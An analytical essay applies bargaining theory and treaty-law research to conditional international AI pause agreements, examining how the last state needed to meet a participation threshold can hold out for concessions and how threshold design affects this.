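# Holdup by the last needed state in a conditional AI pause

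## Conditional pauses and the last signature they need

A conditional AI pause is a state's commitment to halt or limit training of the most capable ("frontier") AI models, which binds the state only once a specified set or number of other states have made it too. Suppose five states must all join before the pause binds any of them, and four have signed. The fifth would also be better off with the pause, but before signing it wants a larger allowance of computing power than the others get, access to their chip technology, or a security guarantee. The four can agree, refuse and wait for the fifth to give way, or abandon the pause and keep racing. The fifth signature adds no more to the pause than each of the first four did, so the fifth state can demand these concessions only because the others have no one else to ask.

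This is holdup: a state uses the fact that the pause cannot start without it to obtain concessions beyond what would make joining worthwhile.

Several groups have published plans for a pause, all of which require the United States and China to take part. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario, called Plan A, in which the two governments delay superintelligence to 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the timetable as a deal in 2029, a pause in 2035 once models match top human experts, and a restart in 2040. According to a forum summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal would start with those two countries and later include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial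 Superintelligence* (2025), also relies on a coalition led by the United States and China.

A third plan is called "conditional" in a different sense. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers who train a model with more than a stated amount of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, would have to submit it to audits overseen by AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, the member states would have to make sure that its development paused. The condition is therefore a finding about risk, and a state could be under the treaty's rules for years without pausing anything. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty needs the United States and China to be effective,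 but they don't make the two countries' membership a condition for the treaty to bind. A treaty could have both conditions, one on membership and one on risk.

The proposals in their review also disagree widely on what a treaty should cover. Their compute thresholds for regulation range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A low threshold would cover developers in many more countries, so more states would have something to give up by signing.

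As of December 2026, no government has adopted any of these plans. The closest that autumn's diplomacy came was an unwritten understanding about military decisions, described in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is the article's term for AI). Claims about how states would bargain over an AI pause are therefore inferences from theory and from agreements on other subjects.

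### Why a state would sign only on condition

Each state fears pausing alone. American laboratories and policymakers worry that a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A forum post, *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, attributes the same worry to both governments. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) say in *Who Can Say No?* that a laboratory that pauses while the rest continue may lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer, and that the same holds for countries.

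Gan models a leading country that halts while a follower, six months behind, keeps going. The follower initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. Diffusion shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. These figures are inputs and outputs of a scenario, and Gan does not present them as estimates of any real country. Still, the six-month lag is close to the gap of around seven months that Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes between American and Chinese models. On these figures, a leader that stops alone has about a year before it loses its lead. That is some comfort but hardly enough to base a national policy on, and a follower that stops alone would not have even that year.

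Suppose each of five states gets 10 if all five pause, 4 if all five race, and 0 if it pauses and the others don't. A state can expect to gain from pausing unconditionally only if it thinks the chance that all the others will follow is above 40 percent, since 0.4 × 10 equals the 4 it could have had by racing.

An assurance contract removes the gamble because it is a promise to contribute that takes effect only if enough others promise the same, as on a crowdfunding site that charges backers only when a project reaches its target. A state that signs such a promise gets 10 if the other four sign. If even one refuses, no state is bound, and the signer keeps racing and gets the 4 it would have had anyway, not the 0. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same rule for laboratories, so that stops on training and release take effect only when a set number of laboratories have signed in advance.

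The contract addresses each country's fear of being alone when the pause begins, but it doesn't prevent cheating afterwards. In Gan's model, both countries gain from a mutual pause, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret, so somebody has to pay for monitoring. Even with monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium in the model. If each country expects the other to race, both will race, so a pause that would benefit both may never start.

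### Signature, ratification and the threshold

A treaty's final clauses contain the condition. A government's signature shows that it accepts the text and means to join. Ratification is the state's final consent to its obligations, often after a vote in the legislature. Entry into force is the moment the treaty begins to bind its parties, and it usually comes some time after enough of them have ratified. Article 24(1) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) leaves that moment to the treaty's terms or to the states that negotiated it. *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo, 2014), an undergraduate paper that classifies 74 treaties, points out that states therefore have no obligations under a treaty they have signed and ratified until its condition is met.

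The "last signature" is therefore, strictly speaking, the last ratification. A state can sign early, win praise for it, and then demand concessions when the treaty reaches its legislature.

The participation threshold is the number, share or list of states that must join before the agreement binds anyone. For an AI pause it could take three forms:

- a count of states: the pause binds once any twenty states have ratified it;
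- a share of some quantity: it binds once the states that have ratified hold 80 percent of the world's AI compute;
- a list of named states: it binds once the United States, China and three others, each named in the text, have ratified it.

Diallo codes a threshold as low if it is a simple count of states, and as high if it requires particular states or groups of states. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties in the sample had a high threshold. Diallo argues that states set high thresholds when they fear free-riding, where a state benefits from others' restraint without sharing the burden. This explanation fits the results only loosely, since Diallo had expected human rights treaties to have high thresholds too, but it suits a pause, where one large state that stayed out could undermine everyone else's restraint. The threshold also affects whether states want to join. Diallo cites Rebecca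 Johnson's 2009 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, which found that officials in ratification debates often consider the threshold when they judge the merits of joining. A threshold that is too low makes the treaty look ineffective, while one that is too high may prevent it from ever taking effect, as Diallo illustrates with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

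A state is pivotal when the other willing states cannot meet the threshold without it but can with it. If T is the threshold, w is the state's own weight and W is the combined weight of all the other willing states, the state is pivotal when W < T ≤ W + w.

Suppose five willing states hold 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 percent of the world's AI compute, and the pause needs states holding 80 percent to join. If the state with 15 percent refuses, the others still hold 85 percent and the pause goes ahead. If the state with 25 percent refuses, the others hold only 75 percent and the pause fails. Only the two largest states are pivotal at this threshold. At 90 percent, the states with 15 and 12 percent become pivotal too, because losing either one leaves the rest with 85 or 88 percent. If the treaty instead lists the states that must join, every listed state is pivotal, however small. If it requires only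 a certain number of states, none is pivotal as long as more are willing than the treaty needs.

### Three reasons to refuse

A holdout is a state that delays or refuses to join, for whatever reason. Whether it is engaging in holdup depends on its reasons.

The last needed state may lose more from the pause than it gains. In the invented numbers, such a state gets 4 from racing and only 2 from a pause by all five. Its government may think the dangers of AI are remote or the economic gains enormous; Finke notes that signatories may differ in how strongly they believe in either. Or it may fear the inspections. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman (2020) that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. A payment worth 2 would make up the state's loss, and it is reasonable for the state to ask for one.

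A free-rider refuses for a different reason. It wants the others to pause while it keeps training, which might be worth 12 to it. If four of the five states were enough to start the pause, it could stay out and get the 12. But if all five must join, its refusal stops the pause for everybody and leaves it with 4, so a free-rider under that rule must be betting that the others will eventually lose patience and start without it.

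The state in the opening example gets 10 from the pause and 4 without it, so it would gain 6 by signing on the terms already agreed. Only this case is holdup, because the state asks for 3 more when it would already gain by signing.

A state's demand can combine fair compensation with holdup. A state that loses 2 from the pause and asks for 5 has a fair claim to 2. Once the others cover that loss, it has nothing to lose by signing, so the remaining 3 is holdup.

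Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of state they face, because all three kinds say that the terms are not good enough. A pause's value to a government depends on its beliefs about AI and on how its own programmes are going, and it knows both better than its rivals do. A state that would gain from the pause also has good reason to pose as one that would lose, since a request for compensation sounds better than a demand for tribute. A state may object that inspectors in its data centres would learn military secrets, and that may well be true. Its partners can offer different inspection rules and see whether the objection goes away, but this is a weak test, because a state that accepts chips instead may never have cared about the inspectors, or it may have a real loss that the chips make up for.

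### What the signatories have already sunk

Contract economics uses the word "holdup" for a related problem with a different cause. For example, a parts maker spends 10 million on tooling that fits only one carmaker's models, expecting to recover the money through the price of the parts. Once the tooling is in place, the carmaker offers a lower price that covers only wages and materials. The parts maker accepts because the tooling is worthless to anyone else and a low price is better than no sale. The carmaker has this power because the parts maker has already spent the money.

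The four signatories of a conditional pause are in a better position. Until the threshold is met, they have no obligations and are still training models. They have lost little beyond the effort of negotiating and perhaps a hard fight over ratification at home. If the fifth state never signs, they are roughly where they would have been without a treaty. The fifth state can exploit only the gain they hope for, and they can reject demands that would cancel out that gain.

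This changes if the four stop training on the day they sign, to reduce the danger at once or to show good faith. Suppose the fifth state is the follower in Gan's scenario. It closes more of the gap every month it haggles and catches up after 12 months, or after only 4.4 if it has as much compute as the leader. The four can resume training, and may have more compute than before if their installed stock kept growing, but they cannot recover the lost months. Their disagreement payoff, what they get if bargaining fails, has fallen while the fifth state's has risen, and a party with a poor fallback tends to concede more. If the fifth state is itself the leader, it pulls further ahead while the others wait. Either way, the early pausers are in a weaker bargaining position than signatories who keep training until the treaty binds them.

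Early inspections carry a similar but smaller risk. Plan A would have each side declare its compute and admit inspectors to count chips and audit data centres. A state that did so before the agreement took effect could not take back what its rivals had learned.

Not all early spending weakens a signatory's bargaining position, though. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development. Governments would then use it when the political will exists. They argue that the same ability to monitor and restrict AI would help against terrorism and other security threats. If they are right, the investment keeps much of its value even if the fifth state never signs, so the fifth state has less to exploit than the carmaker had.

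## How a needed state's bargaining power arises and how large it is

How much the last needed state can demand for its signature depends on how much the pause is worth to it and to the others. Economists often work out such demands with Nash bargaining, a method the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. It starts from what each party gets if the talks fail. The surplus is the total gain an agreement would add for both parties, and they divide it according to their bargaining strength.

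### The price of the last signature

Count continued racing as zero, so that failure leaves everyone with nothing. Let S be the joint gain of the states that have already signed, v the last state's own gain from the pause, and β (a number from 0 to 1) the share of the surplus that the last state can win. The surplus is S + v, so the last state ends up with β(S + v). The pause itself gives it v, and the others make up the difference with a side payment, or transfer, t:

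t = β(S + v) − v = βS − (1 − β)v

The same value of t maximises (v + t)^β × (S − t)^(1 − β), the product of the two sides' gains, each raised to the power of that side's bargaining strength. Textbooks usually define Nash's solution as the value that maximises this product.

Suppose a pause needs all five potential members. Each state gains 10 from the pause and gives up AI development worth 6, for a net gain of 4. Four have signed and negotiate as a bloc, so the bloc's gain is S = 16 and the last state's is v = 4. If the two sides are equally strong, β = 1/2 and the bloc pays the last state t = 8 − 2 = 6. The last state ends up with 10. The other four share the remaining 10, so each gets 2.5 instead of the 4 it would have had if the fifth had signed without a payment. They are still better off than if they raced, so it makes sense for them to pay.

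The more the last state values the pause, the less it gets for its signature. If v were 16, t would be zero. If the last state instead loses 2 from the pause, v = −2 and t = 9, of which 2 covers the loss and 7 is holdup. The last state also takes half of any increase in the pause's value to the other four, which weakens their reason to spend money in advance on improvements such as better inspection methods. The formula doesn't include the state's size, so a small country on a list of required parties bargains over the same S as a large one.

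The last state's share, β, is the hardest number to pin down. At β = 1 the last state takes the others' whole 16. At β = 1/5 the transfer is zero and all five states keep their 4. They would get the same amount if they negotiated together as equals before anyone had signed, because each would take a fifth of 20. Much of the last state's power therefore comes from the order of signing. It gets half in the example because the other four have already settled terms among themselves and bargain with it as a single party.

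### Why every state would rather be last

If the last state gets 10 and each of the others gets 2.5, every state has a reason to let the rest go first. *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) models the same problem in land sales. A developer needs several plots and buys them one at a time, at final prices, from owners who know what the whole project is worth. If a single plot is worth as much to the developer as to its owner, the last owner gets half the surplus, the one before gets a quarter, and so on back to the first. With a surplus of 20 and four owners, the owners get 1.25, 2.5, 5 and 10, in order of sale. The developer keeps the remaining 1.25 and goes ahead with the project.

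A developer may not start a worthwhile project if a stranded plot is worth less to the developer than to its original owner. For n owners and a loss of d on each stranded plot, Miceli and Segerson show that the developer will begin only if the surplus is at least (2^n − 1 − n) × d. With four owners that is 11d, so if d is 2, a surplus of 20 falls short of the required 22. The payments can be worked out backwards from the last sale. A developer who already holds three plots would lose 6 on them if that sale failed, so the last owner bargains over 26 and takes half, which is 13. By the same reasoning, the third owner takes 5.5 and the second 1.75. These payments total 20.25, more than the whole surplus, before the first owner has received anything above the bare value of the plot, so the developer never starts.

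States that pause early are in a similar position. Suppose the four signatories stop training at once and have each borne their full cost of 6 by the time the fifth state decides. They can't get that cost back, so each now stands to gain 10 if the final talks succeed and nothing if they fail. Their joint gain from success is therefore 40, which raises the transfer to 20 − 2 = 18. Each of the four pays 4.5 on top of the 6 it has already spent and ends up at −0.5, worse off than if it had kept racing. If they have borne only half the cost by then, the transfer is 12 and each still comes out ahead by 1. A government that expects to have borne the full cost before the final talks will not sign early.

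A conditional pause avoids most of this because signatories have no obligations until the threshold is met. Miceli and Segerson examine a close equivalent, in which the developer may cancel earlier purchases if a later negotiation fails. The developer and the owners then share the surplus equally. With four owners and a surplus of 20, each of the five parties gets 4, the same amount each of the five states would have without any side payment.

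On that result, the condition in the treaty would remove the last state's advantage entirely. The result may not apply here, because Miceli and Segerson solve for all the prices together, as if each stayed open until the last was settled, and a text that four legislatures have already approved is much harder to change. The fifth state's price would fall towards zero if the four could credibly threaten to renegotiate everything, but it would stay near 6 if they treated their own terms as fixed.

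(Miceli and Segerson call the late sellers' advantage "holdout". They keep "holdup" for the problem of the parts maker and the carmaker, which needs only two parties.)

Other models deal with how long the waiting lasts. In Menezes and Pitchford (2004), two sellers choose when to start negotiating. A seller stays away from the first round only if their two objects are worth more together than apart, and holdout becomes more likely as that extra value grows. A pause that needs all five states is an extreme case, since four signatures without the fifth achieve nothing.

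In *Collective Hold-Up*, Iaryczower and Oliveros (2022) model an organiser who needs a certain number of parties to agree and meets them one at a time, in random order. Each party can settle or wait for a later meeting. The organiser expects to pay heavily for the last few agreements and so offers little for the first, which gives everyone a reason to wait. When the project is very valuable to the organiser and the parties have strong bargaining power, delay begins with the first agreement. Later agreements then take longer, until so few remain that parties no longer gain by waiting, and the last is reached immediately.

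Their formula for the case in which the parties make all the offers shows how long the delay can be. Suppose there are six candidates for five places, the project is worth 20 to the organiser and 10 to each party, and everyone values a deal one round later at 95 percent of the same deal now. The first agreement takes about 6 rounds on average, the second about 8, the third between 9 and 10, the fourth almost 13, and the fifth only one. If the project is worth twice as much to the organiser, the first four waits double. A more valuable pause could therefore take longer to start, because late signers have more to win. The delay can also reduce the gain so much that the parties would have done better with less bargaining power.

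Iaryczower and Oliveros find that the same delay can still occur when payments fall due only on completion, as they would in a conditional pause, even though early signers could then claim their share before latecomers arrived. Other outcomes also become possible. Their model differs from a treaty negotiation in that one organiser bargains with each party separately and there are more candidates than places. For cases where everyone must agree, they cite Cai (2000), in which patient parties may settle at once or delay, depending on what each expects the others to do.

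If the models are even roughly right, signatures would come quickly at first, then slow well before the count was one short of the threshold. The last state needed would win large concessions but agree quickly. A state that the others can replace with another willing one lacks this bargaining power, since they have no reason to offer it more than the replacement would ask for.

### Who can afford to wait

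How large β is depends heavily on patience. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, sets out the standard formula, which comes from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces what a deal is worth to them. A side that values a deal next round at 95 percent of the same deal now has a discount factor of 0.95. If the four signatories make the first offer, with discount factor F, and the last state has discount factor L, the last state's share is

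β = L(1 − F) / (1 − LF)

In the five-state example, small differences in patience change the price a good deal:

| Last state's discount factor | The four's discount factor | β | Transfer t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 5.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 9.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 2.2 |

In talks over an AI pause, the impatient side would probably be the one that thinks disaster is closest. A government that expects dangerous systems within two years loses a lot with every round of talks, while one that expects them in twenty can wait. The states most alarmed about AI would then concede the most to get the last signature, and a state that shares their alarm would have a reason to hide it.

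Patience on both sides can make agreement harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models states as first bargaining over terms and then enforcing them in a repeated prisoners' dilemma. If states expect to deal with each other for a long time, the terms are easier to enforce because a cheat has more to lose. But that expectation can also make states bargain harder and delay agreement, since they will live with the terms for longer. By that logic, states would fight harder over the terms of a permanent pause than over those of a five-year one.

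### Why the others would believe a refusal

In the example, the fifth state gains 4 even without a payment, so it would do best to sign if the other four refused to pay and clearly meant it. Its demand for 6 works only if they believe it might stay out.

A difficult legislature can make that belief reasonable. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A government bargains with foreign governments (Level I) and must also win approval from the people at home whose consent or cooperation the deal requires (Level II). A country's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that would win approval there, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. Because every party has to approve the same text, the people at home can only accept or reject it, and any amendment reopens the talks.

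In the five-state example, the four signatories could accept any transfer up to 16. The fifth state could accept anything down to −4, meaning it would pay up to 4 itself to get the pause. If its legislature will approve nothing below 9, the win-sets overlap only between 9 and 16, and the four have to pay at least 9 instead of 6. If the legislature insists on 17, the win-sets don't overlap and there is no pause. Putnam describes the same trade-off, in which a smaller win-set improves a country's terms until it makes agreement impossible. He notes that in the British and Argentine talks before the Falklands War, one side or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons.

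Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator often draws power from a "manifest inability to make concessions", for example because the legislature will not change a law in time. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture. Putnam's example is the Panama Canal treaty negotiations, in which the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the text had to satisfy at least 67 senators. Meunier uses the conjecture to argue that the European Union has often done well in trade talks with the United States because its institutions leave its negotiators little room to give way.

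The constraint can come from anyone whose consent matters in practice, not only from a parliament. Putnam gives the example of the Japanese military's special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) argues that formal ratification is rare and that leaders worry more about the voters who can remove them. A one-party state could cite its armed forces or a faction of its leadership as the constraint, although outsiders would find their opposition harder to check than a count of senators.

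Domestic politics can also weaken a refusal. Putnam observes that negotiators sometimes have silent allies in the other side's domestic politics. If a large part of the public in the fifth state wants the pause on the terms already agreed, its government's claim that it could never get those terms approved is hard to believe. The claim is easier to believe when people at home would lose little if the talks failed. For that reason, Putnam expects self-sufficient countries to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains, and names the United States as an example. Whether that holds for AI depends on how many Americans think an uncontrolled race would hurt them.

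### When a difficult legislature fails to help

Formal models support the Schelling conjecture more than its reputation suggests, with some important exceptions. Humphreys adds a third player to Rubinstein's game, a ratifier who can turn down a deal and wait for a better one. All three players prefer any deal to none. Humphreys finds that even with these preferences, a ratifier such as a legislature usually helps the negotiator on its own side.

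The reason is again patience. If two negotiators with discount factors of 0.90 divide a dollar, the one who receives the first offer gets 47 cents. If that negotiator also needs approval from a ratifier with a discount factor of 0.99 and a small stake in whatever the negotiator wins, Humphreys' formula raises the required offer to 91 cents, because the other side must satisfy someone who barely minds waiting. A ratifier with no stake in the split gains nothing by blocking, so its veto makes no difference.

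The conjecture fails in Humphreys' model when the negotiators are very impatient and the stakes are hard to divide. In one example, the negotiators are settling two issues, and each has a discount factor of 0.4, while the ratifier's is 0.99. Without the ratifier, a proposal by the second negotiator gives the first 9 and the second 10. With the ratifier, the payoffs fall to 8.3 and 9.7 because the second negotiator has to change the proposal to please the ratifier. The same might happen in talks over a pause if governments were very impatient and the main demand was hard to grant in part, as a security guarantee is.

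Earlier models had found that domestic constraints could hurt a negotiator, and Humphreys traces their results to particular assumptions. In Mo (1994), domestic rivals can take over the negotiating. In Tarar (2005), the legislature itself gains something if it refuses to ratify. Tarar's assumption could easily hold for AI. A legislature that prefers racing to the pause is content without a better offer, so its veto may prevent the deal instead of winning the state better terms.

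The other four governments also have legislatures, which may refuse to approve what the last state demands. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, models negotiations in which both sides can face this kind of constraint. If one side's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the more constrained side gets a better deal than it would if neither were constrained. When the sides lack full information, the reverse can happen, and delay can leave both worse off than if neither were constrained. A senate that will not ratify without extra chips therefore helps the last state less if the chip suppliers' legislatures are equally hard to satisfy, and least if nobody knows how hard any of the legislatures are to satisfy.

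Governments sometimes sign treaties and then ratify them late or not at all. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson 2011) examines more than 2,500 bilateral investment treaties. Both sides ratified about half of them within two years of signature, but at the end of 2005 a quarter of signed treaties, more than 600, were still not in force. Brazil had signed fourteen and ratified none. Heavier legal requirements for ratification lengthened the delay. Haftel and Thompson also interviewed officials and report that a partner's failure to ratify usually comes as a surprise. A government that warns of domestic obstacles to ratification is therefore describing a real possibility, and its partners cannot easily tell whether the warning is honest or tactical.

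Thoron (2006), in *Sign, then Ratify*, models environmental treaties with a participation threshold and concludes that a state always does better by refusing to sign than by signing and then refusing to ratify. On that view, a state that wants concessions would demand them during negotiations, before signing. That may be right for a government that can foresee its whole position. But a state can also sign in good faith and, as Russia did under the Kyoto Protocol, become pivotal only after another expected party drops out.

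### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that both sides know S and v. Suppose instead that the four signatories know only that the last state either gains 4 or loses 4 from the pause, and that they can make one final offer. Paying 4 brings it in either way and leaves them with 12. Offering nothing leaves them with 16 if the state gains from the pause and zero if it loses. Offering nothing has the higher expected payoff if they think the chance that it gains is above 75 percent, since 0.75 × 16 = 12. But if the state in fact loses from the pause, the pause fails, even though a payment of 4 would have saved it.

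Miceli and Segerson mention that Shavell (2010) uses the term "honest holdouts" for land sellers who ask no more than their land is worth to them. They add that a good project can still fail if the buyer doesn't know these sellers' true price. If a state that gains 4 from the pause is mistaken for an honest holdout and the other four states pay it, it ends up with 8.

Several holdouts at once cause a different problem. If three of the five states have signed and the other two are each waiting to be last, each can reason as the fifth state did and ask for 6. The three signatories gain 12 from the pause, and the two payments would use up all of it. With three states waiting, the demands total 18 and the two signatories have only 8 to give. Some state has to accept less, and a two-party formula doesn't determine which.

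Making the offers public may help. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta (2012) study one buyer facing many sellers and find severe holdout when the offers are secret or the buyer has no alternative to a deal. They find that holdout largely disappears in some cases where the offers are public and the buyer has a worthwhile alternative. Public offers alone would therefore not be enough to prevent holdout for signatories whose only alternative to the pause is the race they want to stop.

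Finally, the formula treats a transfer as money, which costs the givers exactly what the receiver gains. Extra compute for the last state may cost the others more than that, because it also weakens the pause. Suppose each unit of benefit to the last state costs the four k units. With equal bargaining strength, maximising the product of the gains now gives

t = S/(2k) − v/2

Suppose each unit paid to the last state takes k units from the other four. At k = 1, the last state receives a payment of 6. At k = 2, it receives only 2, which takes 4 from the others, so it ends up with 6 in total and they keep 3 each. At k = 4, it receives no payment. A high k therefore protects the signatories from holdup, because every concession reduces the total gain the two sides are bargaining over. But it can also keep out a state that loses from the pause and has a fair claim to compensation. Covering a loss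 of 2 takes 2k from the four, and once k is above 8 that is more than the 16 they stand to gain, so they would turn the state away.

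## The case for high thresholds that make every signature count

The last state has bargaining power because the pause fails without it. Supporters of high thresholds argue that this also gives the state a reason to join, since no state can free-ride when the threshold requires every state to sign.

To see this in the five-state example, suppose that each state that pauses makes all five safer by an amount worth 2 and gives up AI development worth 6. When all five pause, each gains 10 and gives up 6, for the same net gain of 4 as before. A state that pauses alone gets back only 2 of the 6 it gave up, so without a threshold none of them pauses. With a threshold, the outcomes are as follows:

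| States needed | Net gain of each member | Net gain of each outsider | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | no outsiders | 20 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

At a threshold of four, the fifth state stays out, because it gets 8 that way and only 4 by joining. Raising the threshold to five makes it join, because it would then get nothing by staying out.

### Why a target and a refund can be enough

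In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) prove a strong version of this argument for neighbours who want a streetlight. A streetlight is a public good, meaning people can enjoy it whether or not they helped pay for it. All the neighbours offer money at the same time. If the offers reach the cost (the "provision point"), a collector buys the light. Otherwise, everyone gets a refund.

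In one of their examples, the light costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. If each offers 0.5, neither wants to change their offer. A neighbour who offered less would lose a light worth 0.6 to save at most 0.5, and one who offered more would waste money. But both offering nothing is also an equilibrium, since neither would pay the whole 1 alone.

Bagnoli and Lipman rule out this second outcome by assuming that nobody makes an offer that some other offer would always match or beat, and that everyone allows for a small chance that the others make a mistake. It never makes sense to offer more than the light is worth, so each neighbour can expect the other to offer less than 0.6. An offer of 0.4 or less would then always fail, and since the collector refunds failed offers, a neighbour loses nothing by offering a little more. Under these assumptions, the neighbours buy the light whenever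 it is worth more to them together than it costs.

The proof assumes that everyone knows how much the light is worth to everyone else, which Bagnoli and Lipman call a very strong assumption. A neighbour who is unsure how much the others value the light may offer less and accept some risk of losing it. Bagnoli and Lipman show, however, that a small amount of uncertainty weakens the result only slightly.

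The good must also be all or nothing. Suppose two neighbours each value a first light at 1 and a second at 0.7, while one light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. The second light is worth buying because it adds 1.4 in value and only 1.3 in cost. But to pay for both lights, at least one neighbour has to offer more than 1. That neighbour can cut the offer by 1 and lose only the second light, for a net gain of 0.3.

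An AI pause could easily have the same weakness. Negotiators can set a training limit at any level, so a state can ask for a slightly higher limit for itself instead of just signing or refusing, and the others may prefer a slightly weaker pause to none. Bagnoli and Lipman avoid the problem by collecting money in rounds, one light at a time, and stopping as soon as a round falls short, though this requires stronger assumptions about how people play. A treaty could imitate the rounds by setting a separate threshold for each step, such as declaring compute, capping it and then halting training.

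The proof also does not determine how the cost is split. The possible outcomes are exactly those in the "core", which means that no group of neighbours could do better by acting on its own. Any split of the cost qualifies if nobody pays more than the light is worth to them. In the five-state example, the pause costs 30 in lost AI development and is worth 10 to each state. The fifth state can therefore contribute nothing while the other four contribute 7.5 each. The fifth then ends up with 10 and the others with 2.5 each, exactly as they did when the fifth held out for a payment of 6. The proof therefore guarantees the pause but does not rule out holdup.

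Holdup could be even worse for a pause than for a streetlight. Any neighbour's money can replace another's, so four neighbours can buy the light themselves and never need to pay the fifth to join. But four states cannot pause on behalf of a fifth, so the fifth could demand more than the 6 it loses by pausing.

### Choosing the threshold before anyone signs

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) ask in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* why countries that expect to free-ride would agree to a participation threshold. In their three-stage model, countries first choose the minimum number of members, then each decides whether to sign, and finally they all act, with only the members bound by the treaty.

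The five-state example can be solved backwards in the same way. In the last stage, members pause if the threshold has been met, and otherwise everyone races. So in the signing stage, each state knows that all five will join if the threshold is five, but only four will join if it is four. In the opening stage, a state that doesn't know whether it will be outside expects a payoff of 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2 from a threshold of four, so it prefers a threshold of five, which gives it 4. A state that is sure it can stay outside prefers a threshold of four, which gives it 8. Both prefer either threshold to none, because without a threshold nobody pauses.

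Carraro and colleagues find that requiring a minimum number of signatories can let a treaty form and last with only some of the countries in it. This explains why countries often agree on a minimum even when some of them don't intend to sign.

Free-riders are more of a problem when countries differ. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, conclude that requiring everyone to join would be efficient. But they also find equilibria in which the countries choose a rule that lets at least one of them free-ride, which can happen when a country has bargaining power over the rule. In talks on a pause, a state whose support the drafters needed could insist on a threshold that the others can meet without it, using its bargaining power during drafting instead of holding out as the last needed signatory.

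*Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), a worldwide survey of delegates to climate talks, finds that small countries with little bargaining power tend to favour large membership requirements. They may want protection against large countries that would otherwise free-ride. But a high threshold also makes a small country's signature harder to do without, so an interest in holdup would explain the preference equally well.

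### When some states might never ratify

If every state would gain from the pause, a threshold that requires all of them to sign does no harm in these models. But nobody drafting the treaty can be sure that every state would gain.

*Ratification quotas in international agreements* (Kohnz, 2006) includes this uncertainty in its model. Each of N countries chooses whether to pollute. A country that pollutes gains g but lowers every country's payoff by 1, including its own. Each country's g is either high or low, and each country learns its own g only after the countries have set the threshold. If all must ratify and the others are ready to, a country that refuses gets g − N, because everyone then pollutes, while one that ratifies gets 0. It ratifies as long as g is no more than N. With five countries, a country with g = 4 will ratify when all five are needed. If the threshold were four and the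 others were ready to ratify, it would refuse, because the treaty would go ahead without it and it would gain 4 and lose only 1.

A country that values its pollution at 6 will not ratify at any threshold unless the others pay it, and Kohnz's model has no side payments. If such countries may exist, the best threshold when all decide at once is the lowest one at which the low-gain countries still ratify. If each country has a 10 percent chance of never ratifying, a rule that needs every country fails 41 percent of the time with five countries and 88 percent of the time with twenty.

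Kohnz also shows that the threat of collapse is weaker when some countries would behave well anyway. Suppose low-gain countries don't pollute even without a treaty, and each country has a probability p of being one of them. A high-gain country then ratifies only if

g ≤ 1 + (N − 1)(1 − p)

With five countries and p at one half, the limit falls from 5 to 3. For an AI pause, this is a reason not to fill the list of required states with countries that have no frontier AI programme. They would not race if the pause failed, so requiring their signatures does not make refusal any worse for an AI power, but it does let each of these countries block the pause.

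Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) are more optimistic, finding that the best ratification level changes fairly little with circumstances and that a large number of countries may improve a treaty's prospects. However, Kohnz points out that their best level depends on how a treaty's benefits are distributed across countries. Governments disagree about how the benefits of an AI treaty would be distributed, so negotiators could not simply copy a threshold from a climate treaty.

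A state may also want the pause when it signs but not when its legislature votes. Köke and Lange (2013), in *Negotiating Environmental Agreements under Ratification Uncertainty*, an early conference draft, distinguish shocks that affect all countries from shocks that affect only one. A nuclear accident may turn voters in many countries against nuclear power, while a change of government affects a single country. The best threshold in their model maximises the expected number of ratifying countries, which is the threshold multiplied by the chance of reaching it. (No country ratifies once the treaty has enough members, since it does better as a free-rider.)

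Suppose each of five legislatures has a 90 percent chance of approving the pause. If they all move together, a threshold of five gives an expected 4.5 members and a threshold of four gives 3.6. If they decide independently, all five have only a 59 percent chance of approving, so a threshold of five gives an expected 2.95 members. At least four approve with a 92 percent chance, so a threshold of four gives 3.67. Köke and Lange recommend full participation when uncertainty comes only from common shocks, and find that a lower threshold can be better when national shocks dominate. A serious AI accident would probably be a common shock, while elections and disputes within a ruling party would be national ones.

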